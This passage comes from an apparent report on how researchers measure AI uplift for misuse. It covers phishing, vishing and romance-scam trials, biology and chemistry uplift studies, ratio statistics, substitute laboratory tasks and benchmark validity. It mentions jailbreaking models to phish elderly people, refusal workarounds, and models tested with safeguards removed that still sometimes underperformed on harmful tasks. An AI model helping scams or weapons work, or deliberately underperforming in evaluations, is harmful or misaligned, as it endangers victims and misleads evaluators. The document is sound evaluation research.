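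The result also depends on the click rate. With the 10% rate from the larger trial instead of 54%, using the AI would lose about $18 an hour in the middle case. At the Russian wages that Heiding and colleagues considered, it would still make about $11 an hour. They estimated that building the software would take 260 hours and cost about $16,000. At Russian wages, an attacker would need about 10,000 targets to recover that cost with a 54% click rate, but about 90,000 with a 10% rate.

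Better data on what happens after the click would narrow these estimates. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, people entered their login details in response to 3% of the emails that asked for them, while the click rate across all emails was 12.5%. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that also supports measuring leaked passwords and reports to security staff as well as clicks. Other protections may still stop an attacker from using a stolen password to make money.

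### Other targets and longer scams

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a trial with 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them, or 11%, clicked on an AI-written email. The researchers sent 268 emails, so the success rate per email was 4.5%. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI-written emails did better than ordinary scam emails would have.

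*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an automated AI caller, which got sensitive information from 124 of 240 participants (52%) over the phone. The participants were playing a company secretary and the information was fake, so they had nothing of their own to lose and may have been more willing to give it away.

Gressel and colleagues tested the slower, trust-building part of a romance-baiting scam. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI system. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

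That is 10 people compared with 4, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

Despite this result, Gressel and colleagues found no syndicate that had automated the whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than the AI. Cheaper models, or police raids on the compounds where the workers are held, could change that without any improvement in the AI's performance.

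## Comparing people with and without the AI system

Most of the phishing trials compared an AI system with people doing the same job. For biological and chemical weapons, researchers usually want to measure uplift, meaning how much the system improves a person's performance, because a person still has to do the laboratory work.

Suppose 60% of people with a chatbot write a workable plan. The chatbot has added little if 55% of similar people can do so with a search engine, but a great deal if only 5% can.

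Asking experts how much a system helped them is quicker, but their impressions vary. In September 2026 Anthropic published chemists' ratings of its model Claude Mythos 5.1, on a scale from 0 (no more useful than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Experts who had tested an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, told Anthropic that it helped them most with subjects they knew little about, but one warned that people may just not notice errors outside their own field.

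Organisations also use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The research organisation RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance, while the UK government's AI safety institute has used it for assistance to people who intend harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants.

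### Three conditions and a ratio

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that every uplift study include at least three conditions:

1. People do the task alone, with search engines and other ordinary resources.
2. The AI system does the same task alone.
3. People do the task with the AI system, using the interface they would have in real life.

One definition of uplift is the ratio U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people with the AI system and H is the performance of people alone. A value of 1 means the system made no difference, and a value below 1 means people did worse with it.

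Testing the AI alone helps to explain where a gain came from. If people with the system do no better than the system alone, they may only be passing on its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore add a second ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which exceeds 1 only when the combination beats both the people alone and the AI alone.

In an invented example, people alone score 10%, the AI alone scores 40%, and people with the AI score 30%. U is 3, so the AI helped a lot. S is 0.75, so the participants would have done better by copying the AI's answers. An attacker who learned to do that could reach 40%, and a study without the AI-alone condition would not show this.

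### What the ratio leaves out

An increase from 1% to 4% and an increase from 20% to 80% both give U = 4. If 1,000 people each make one attempt, the first increase adds 30 successes and the second adds 600.

U is undefined when nobody succeeds unaided, because the formula then divides by zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite and as a sign of a new ability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But a small control group can score zero even when the task is possible without AI. Ten people who each have a 10% chance of success will all fail about 35% of the time, so a test can produce an infinite ratio when the true ratio is modest. If nobody succeeds in either group, the ratio is zero divided by zero and has no value.

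The control group's success rate also limits how high the ratio U can go. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect a study should be designed to detect. If more than 20% of the control group succeed, U can't reach 5 even if everyone with the AI succeeds.

Many studies report an odds ratio instead, because a common statistical model for yes-or-no results produces one. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. If an AI system multiplies those odds by 4.7, they rise to 1.175, which is a 54% chance. Someone who reads "4.7 times the odds" as "4.7 times as likely" would wrongly expect a 94% chance.

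| Success without AI | Success with AI | Percentage points added | U | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 3 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 20% | 80% | 60 | 4 | 16 |
| 20% | 54% | 34 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 0% | 10% | 10 | Undefined | Undefined |

The two ratios are close when success is rare but diverge as it becomes more common. Reporting both success rates avoids confusion because readers can then calculate either ratio.

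### Designing a fair comparison

People who choose to use an AI system may be more motivated or better with computers than people who don't. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in such traits. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used it for only part of their trial of 57 novices. They randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to work with or without AI, while the other ten switched between the two from one task to the next. Switching controls for differences in ability, but what a participant learned from the AI on one task could help with the next task without it, which would make the uplift look smaller.

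Researchers must also decide what the control group may use. Zhang and colleagues allowed ordinary web searches but told people to avoid the AI summaries that search engines now display. They logged AI use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. Secret AI use by the control group would shrink the measured uplift.

A control group without AI becomes less realistic as more people use AI every day. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. That baseline is suited to measuring how much AI has changed the danger overall. It doesn't show how much a new release adds when attackers can already use last year's models. Measuring that would require giving the control group one of those models.

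Giving both groups a lot of help can hide uplift from AI. For a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the main scientific paper on the method. People without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped most with finding the right literature, which participants no longer had to do once they were given the paper.

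Training in using the AI system can matter as much as access to it. A participant may have used a chatbot for a few hours, while a determined attacker could practise for months. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance how well participants should know the system, what extra software they get, and whether they can use the system repeatedly, and to vary these conditions where possible. Some of Anthropic's recent exercises pair each biologist with a specialist in using language models.

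Participants always know whether they have an AI system, because no placebo exists for one. Graders don't have to know, but they may be able to tell from the text. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, responses written with AI were about 38 words longer and contained more step-by-step lists. A scoring guide can also reward length. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 without human participants in June 2026, it scored 0.77 on a virology task, compared with 0.81 for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed such drops to shorter answers that skipped small steps worth points in the scoring guide. Questions with fixed answers avoid this problem, but they are less like planning an attack.

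Researchers register an analysis in advance by writing down the main measure, the comparison and the statistical method before collecting data. Without this record, researchers with eight sets of tasks and several ways to score them can emphasise whichever result looks most striking. Public registration could reveal sensitive details of a weapons-related study, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep restricted registers and review each plan independently.

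Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence should be. Vaccaro and colleagues accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want only light corrections for testing many things at once, because missing a dangerous model is worse than wrongly flagging a safe one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets the limit at 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect. The looser limit makes sense for deciding whether to add a filter that takes little effort, and the stricter one for a scientific claim that others will build on.

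Researchers must keep the model version the same throughout, or at least record any change. They must also decide whether to test the model with safeguards, without them, or both. Testing only with safeguards can understate the help available to a determined attacker, while testing both versions would show how much uplift the safeguards prevent. Removing safeguards isn't always completely effective. Anthropic noticed that its unrestricted version of Mythos 5 still occasionally considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small share of harmful or dual-use biology tasks.

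### The first controlled trials

Two trials published in early 2024 included control groups, which the MIT classroom exercise had lacked. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people work in teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher.

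The RAND teams used public versions of the models, and some struggled with refusals. A team that spends hours rephrasing questions may do worse than one that searches the web. The trial therefore measured how much a restricted chatbot helped people with limited skill at getting around its restrictions. Its result is weak evidence of how much the same models could have helped without safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. It compared participants who had GPT-4 and the internet with participants who had only the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 points for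 experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse, so refusals can't explain why their gain was small.

Both trials tested models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Few developers followed with similar trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one trial for Anthropic and none for six other large developers, including OpenAI despite its earlier work. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put stricter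 protections on Claude Opus 4.

### Fifty-seven novices

Zhang and colleagues wanted a longer trial with a wider choice of models. Their participants could use several leading systems from mid-2025 and compare the answers. The ten people without technical backgrounds, who had studied subjects such as English, psychology and film, worked through six sets of biology questions over two months. The 47 with programming experience typically did one longer task each, with a time limit of up to 13 hours. All the work was on a computer.

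Novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was the virology task for which everyone received the key paper. On a test of laboratory problem-solving in virology, the average score was 28% with AI and 5% without it. On a similar test about human pathogens, the average was 41% with AI and 10% without it.

The abstract reports that novices with AI were "4.16 × more accurate" than those without, but this figure appears to be an odds ratio. Its confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is labelled as one for an odds ratio, and the other numbers fit that reading. Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised overall accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.5 times as high, whereas 4.16 times as high would be about 21%. From a 5% baseline, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with AI. The gain is large on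 any of these measures, but novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

Participants with AI were often overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, their average score was about 45%, compared with 35% for equally confident people without AI.

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of questions for which they had experts' scores. For example, the virology experts scored 22% and the novices with AI scored 28%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison shows that AI and extra time together can make up for missing training on such questions, but not how much of this was due to the AI.

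The AI alone often did better than novices with AI. On a test of molecular biology methods, the AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%, so S was about 0.5. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%, respectively. Many participants checked the AI's answers, and some probably replaced good answers with worse ones. On these tasks, a trial of assisted novices underestimates how well someone could do by trusting the AI more.

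The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants had found questions from this set online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early. Participants attempted only 18 questions, with one participant per question. The result is therefore weak evidence that people improve on the AI's work.

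Safeguards don't seem to have hindered participants much, but the trial measured this less well than the headline figure suggests. The abstract says that 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information. A language model sorted participants' written comments into categories, and the 89.6% are those whose comments showed no sign of difficulty. This includes anyone who had trouble but didn't mention it. The model also classified 22% of participants as mentioning AI refusals when they were working without AI, so its categories are probably unreliable.

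The trial is good evidence that AI systems from mid-2025 greatly improved novices' written answers to hard biology questions, even though only ten people wrote most of those answers. It doesn't show that the novices could have done the work, and a laboratory trial with 153 novices found no significant improvement on its main measure.

### Developers' trials with experts

The tests of Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety) come close to the design with three conditions. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 working hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also did the task five times by itself. Anthropic removed the model's safeguards for the trial.

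Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and those with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet-only control group, though that group had only six people. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 working alone, so the biologists seem to have added little.

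These results show how much U depends on the choice of measure. There were about a third fewer critical failures with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6. If the score is the number of failures avoided, it rises from 11.4 to 13.7 out of 18, a ratio of only 1.2. If the score is the share of protocols that would work, every group scores zero and U is undefined. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio partly because it has no units and can therefore be compared between studies, but such comparisons mean little unless the studies define success similarly.

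The average was better with the new model, but the best protocol with either model had two critical failures. If a threat depends on the most capable attackers, that is a reason to give the better average less weight. The groups' conditions also matter. In an earlier trial, biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the group with the newer Opus 4.6, but they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

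Anthropic's other trial of Mythos Preview had no control group. Ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and outside experts judged the plans and how much the model had contributed. They found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. The trial is useful evidence about the quality of the plans, but the graders had to guess what the biologists would have written without AI.

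Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 in a chemistry trial with seven chemists who had the model and three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. It also ran a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams whose biologist did not specialise in plant disease beat all the teams whose biologist did.

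Anthropic took this result to mean that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Yet if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. Every team also had the AI, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have been ahead without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody measured this.

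In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. This makes it more plausible that generalists with AI can come close to specialists on this kind of task, although it is still unclear how much the AI contributed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results for its November model, Mythos 5.2. In a newer exercise, graders estimated that the reports teams wrote with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without AI, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Specialists wrote the highest-rated report, and no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders' average estimate for Mythos 5 was much higher, at 72.5 days, but the tasks were different, so the gap doesn't mean that the newer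 model helps less. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed its mind.

New models come out faster than researchers can run large trials. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how U changes with benchmark scores, and then predicting U for each new model from its scores. Researchers would run trials as spot checks or when a prediction was worrying. The scores in Zhang and colleagues' trial suggest such predictions will be difficult. AI alone scored higher on the molecular biology test than on the human pathogen test (49% compared with 41%), but novices with AI scored much lower on it (25% compared with 41%). Predictions may work better for successive models on a single task, but researchers would first need to run several trials on that task.

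### Novices or experts

The reason to test novices is that there are so many of them. Weapons programmes have long depended on scarce expertise, and Zhang and colleagues argue that AI could remove this barrier for people who previously posed no threat. If it did, the number of possible attackers would grow enormously.

Experts start much closer than novices to being able to cause harm. Suppose a plan has 18 critical steps, as in the Mythos Preview trial, and a person has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If AI raises a novice's chance at each step from 50% to 70%, the chance of getting all 18 right rises from about 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 600. If it raises an expert's chance at each step from 90% to 95%, the chance of getting all 18 right rises from 15% to 40%.

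U is more than 400 for the novice and less than 3 for the expert. But AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds by about 25 percentage points for the expert and only 0.16 for the novice. On these invented figures, AI adds more danger through novices than through experts only if novices make over 150 times as many attempts. That might be true of fraud, which tempts many people, but it is harder to judge for biological weapons, where attempts of any kind are rare.

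Experts may also get more out of the same system. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 gave more useful help to people with more scientific expertise. Users of Mythos 5.1 who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students, although neither gain was statistically significant. A trial in which novices still fail could therefore miss the stage at which AI makes experts dangerous.

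But experts already know much of what a model could tell them, and there are fewer of them. The crop disease exercises point to a group between novices and experts, trained scientists working outside their own speciality. They can run experiments and recognise many mistakes, and the model may supply the specialist knowledge they lack. They far outnumber the specialists in any one dangerous field.

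Anthropic has separate thresholds for these groups. One covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. The other covers helping well-resourced teams develop new ones, which would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached the first threshold, so its assessment now focuses on experts. The review urges Anthropic to expand its tests with people and commission independent risk assessments. For testing expert uplift, the most useful addition would be specialists and generalists who do the same task without AI.

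## Whether a safe substitute task predicts the harmful one

Most uplift trials in biology end with a written answer, because letting participants make a weapon would be dangerous and illegal. Phishing is easier to test realistically, since a researcher can send a deceptive email and replace the theft with an explanation. With biological and chemical weapons, the work itself is dangerous, so researchers use substitute tasks. These tasks are informative about an attack only if performance on them carries over to the real task.

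### What a substitute must share with the real task

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, list five properties of a good laboratory substitute, in order of importance:

- Safe: it involves no hazardous materials, and no likely mistake could create any.
- Resolving: very few people can complete it without AI, which leaves room for AI to make a difference.
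- Representative: the kind of attacker in question would need similar steps and have similar equipment.
- Segmented: participants can attempt the later parts even if they fail the earlier ones.
- Objective: measurements decide who succeeded, not an observer's impression.

Changes that make a task safer usually make it less like the attack. The task also shouldn't be too hard, because a trial can't measure much if almost nobody succeeds even with AI.

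AI may help more with one task than another even when both need the same skills. Thousands of students learn routine laboratory procedures each year from good manuals and videos, so people with only the internet may do fairly well and AI may add little. A dangerous procedure may have few public guides. AI would help more there if it could fill the gaps, but it may also have learned less about the procedure and make more mistakes. A trial of the routine procedure could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps with the dangerous one.

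Safeguards can also make a substitute misleading. If a model helps with the harmless task but refuses the harmful one, the substitute overstates the help an ordinary user would get.

### From exam questions to laboratory work

Multiple-choice questions are the least realistic of the common substitutes because someone choosing from a list doesn't have to come up with the answer or use it. *BioTIER* (2026) gives the example of GPQA, a science exam with about 105 graduate-level biology questions that should be hard to answer with a search engine.

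A low score is still useful, because a model that can't pass the exam is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, explains that companies once used low biology scores to help rule out danger. They no longer can, because models now outperform experts on most of these tests.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to laboratory work because it tests the ability to work out why an experiment went wrong and how to fix it. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94% of expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the leading models' scores at around 52% and the experts' at about 22%.

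However, the expert who wrote the question has already done part of the task by noticing the problem, picking out the details that matter and describing them in technical terms. A novice may not know that an experiment has failed, let alone which details to mention.

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested whether AI agents can pick out the important details for themselves. (This benchmark is different from the older LAB-Bench.) They gave agents real records from drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked them to choose the next experiment in 20 cases. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria.

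The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An attacker would need to know which hint to give. The scoring criteria come from what each laboratory decided, so an agent could also lose points for a different but sensible choice.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI used raw data because tests built from charts in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

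Written plans test whether someone can combine many answers. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection had novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection gave some novices its new model, Beam, and others an existing model, Kimi K3, to measure what Beam would add. Graders looked for 14 elements that a plan would need to work in a laboratory.

Reflection acknowledges that this trial didn't test hands-on skill, troubleshooting, access to materials or whether the plans would work. Researchers could check part of this safely by having skilled technicians carry out written plans for a harmless procedure. If higher-scoring plans did not succeed more often, the scoring guide would be a poor substitute for laboratory testing.

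Different written tasks can also produce different results for the same model. In earlier trials that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and 1.82 times as high on reconstructing a virus on paper. For the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, the ratios on the same two tasks were 1.5 and 1.32.

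The virus trials tested experts, so the participants may explain some of the difference. But the choice of task could still affect a company's decision. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Anthropic set a threshold of 2 in advance for the expert trials, and Opus 4 would have exceeded it on the acquisition task.

Hands-on work with harmless materials is the most realistic of these substitutes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift figures from hands-on tests with those from written or computer-based tests. It recommends measuring separately how much AI helps people find information, plan experiments, troubleshoot, do the physical work and recover from failure.

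### The Active Site trial

The main evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research nonprofit Active Site. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone (76 people) or with the internet and AI (77). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

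The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. Hong and colleagues blocked the internet group's access to AI tools and barred both groups from asking other people for help.

Participants had five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Together, these resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two tasks were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later task in measuring RNA.

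Hong and colleagues gave participants goals but no instructions. Participants had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The success rates below come from Active Site's summary of the trial, except those for cell culture and the full set of core tasks, which are more exact figures from the paper.

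| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main measure, chosen in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it did, so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete all three. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a difference in either direction.

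Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit from AI. If AI made no difference, a gap in its favour at least as large as the one observed would arise about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who kept attending, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable than one that includes everyone assigned, because group assignment may have affected who kept attending.

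Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimate suggests a modest benefit, but the range includes no benefit. They added this analysis because low completion rates had weakened the planned ones, so it deserves less weight than a comparison chosen in advance.

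The researchers split four of the tasks (all except the warm-up) into a total of 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on every step except the last step of molecular cloning. This suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress, but the 21 favorable results aren't independent evidence, because someone who gets further in a task also counts as a success at every earlier step.

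The results also show that testing the parts of an attack separately can give a misleading estimate of success at the whole. *ABC-Bench* (2026) recommends that benchmarks cover the individual steps on a path to harm, so that their combined scores can help estimate overall success. But multiplying the success rates for the study's three core tasks gives about 2% with AI and 1% without it, well below the actual 5% and 7%. Success on one task was linked to success on another, partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production.

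In some ways, the trial was easier than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to acquire materials, and the virus was simpler to make than influenza. They also did the tasks separately and didn't have to combine the results into one process. If AI is especially helpful for setting up a laboratory or connecting the steps, the trial would not have measured that help.

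The trial was harder in other ways, because participants had only eight weeks, couldn't study the tasks between sessions and couldn't ask a knowledgeable friend. One of the trial's authors wrote in the METR post that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

### The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, a job that takes about three days. All ten could use the internet, and five also had OpenAI's model o1.

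Three of the five people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the group without AI but describes only two.

An expert helped participants who got stuck, which makes it hard to tell what either group could have done alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to measure uplift well. They suggest making such tasks harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. But a trial with mislabelled samples would partly measure how well AI helps people spot wrong labels, a skill that may have little to do with an attack.

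The pilot was more useful for showing how AI advice can go wrong. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found this version distracting and mostly relied on its text. The text-only setup used in the pilot seemed to solve these problems, but some people lost time reading its long answers.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that laboratory trials will usually be too small for firm statistical conclusions, so researchers should record in detail what participants do. The Active Site trial shows that larger trials are possible, and its detailed records help to explain its result.

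### Why novices gained so little in the laboratory

In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI models from the same period raised novices' average VCT score from 5% to 28%, a more than fivefold increase. The pooled estimate for laboratory tasks was only 1.4-fold.

Part of the gap comes from using ratios of success rates, since AI could not have doubled the internet group's 55% success rate at cell culture. But the odds ratios also differ widely, at about 7 for the VCT and 1.8 for cell culture.

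One explanation is that novices lacked hands-on skill. Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing rather than by reading. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera counts muscle memory and sense memory as part of this knowledge and argues that people learn it from mentors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

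A lack of hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation. Experts had expected novices to find cell culture hard because it depends on hands-on skill, but 55% of the internet group managed it without AI. AI also seemed to help most with this task.

Another possibility is that the AI gave bad advice. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but often recommended the wrong components for the cloning task. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to request the right ones.

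Participants may also have used the AI poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help diagnose a failed experiment. Some hardly used the AI. However, heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

That finding doesn't rule out that participants used the AI poorly, because people who are struggling may ask more questions, and the number of questions doesn't measure their quality. A better test would randomly assign some participants to much longer training in using AI.

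These explanations imply different things about future models. If a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle, better written advice would change little. If the advice was wrong, a more accurate model could increase uplift quickly. If novices asked poor questions, training or a better interface could help them even with the same model.

### What went wrong in the cloning task

In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used participants' notebooks and AI conversations to investigate the cloning task. According to the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group had requested materials, 56 of them the correct ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. The other 44 appeared to have known what to use but failed at the hands-on work.

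However, many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were correct. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt, they found that only 29 had used both a combination and a method that could have worked.

| What happened in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used a combination that could not work | 27 |
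| Used a workable combination but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable combination and method, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who used a workable approach, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41% rather than the 21% calculated from the original count of 56. With only 29 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with the 18% of the internet group who succeeded in the trial. The estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, wrong choices of approach could have hidden a substantial benefit.

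Hands-on problems also mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach still failed. But more people (31) used an unworkable approach, and better advice might have prevented many of those failures.

It is hard to separate the effect of bad advice from an AI from the effect of using the AI poorly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave much less reliable advice when participants asked poor questions. Models from 2026 avoid several of the mistakes found in that trial, so a novice today might get a correct answer where a participant asking the same question would have been misled.

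These findings weaken the claim that hands-on skill alone explains the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Choosing components for the cloning task needs no laboratory work, so a computer-based test of that choice, using the kinds of questions novices ask, could have revealed the weakness before the trial. High VCT scores didn't reveal it, probably because experts wrote the questions and the test covers different problems.

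Rodriguez and colleagues expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift. That is likely for the cloning task, but the accuracy of a model's advice is only a substitute measure for laboratory success. A new trial would have to measure how many novices follow the better advice and then complete the physical work.

### Validating a substitute by task similarity

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical check on how well a substitute predicts the real task, with four steps:

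1. Rate each task on 18 characteristics, such as its complexity, the knowledge and tools it requires, and how easily someone could detect it.
2. Use the ratings to calculate how similar the substitute is to the real task.
3. Measure uplift on both tasks, for many pairs of tasks, and check whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other.
4. Estimate how the chance that a substitute is valid depends on its similarity to the real task.

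If a and b are two tasks' ratings on a characteristic and w is that characteristic's weight, the proposed formula for the tasks' similarity is S = Σwab / (Σwa × Σwb). Doubling every weight halves S even though neither task has changed. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, doesn't have this flaw.

In the last step, Vaccaro and colleagues use the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁S)), where S is the similarity between the two tasks and P is the chance that the substitute is valid. Researchers would estimate β₀ and β₁ from data. A worked example compares writing a protocol for a harmless protein with planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. Vaccaro and colleagues give these tasks a similarity of 0.78, which leads to an 88% chance that the substitute is valid.

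The numbers in this example are only illustrative. With the same β₀ and β₁, a substitute with a similarity of 0 would still have a 68% chance of being valid, and one with a similarity of 1 would have a 91% chance. The example therefore gives no evidence that similarity can distinguish valid substitutes from invalid ones.

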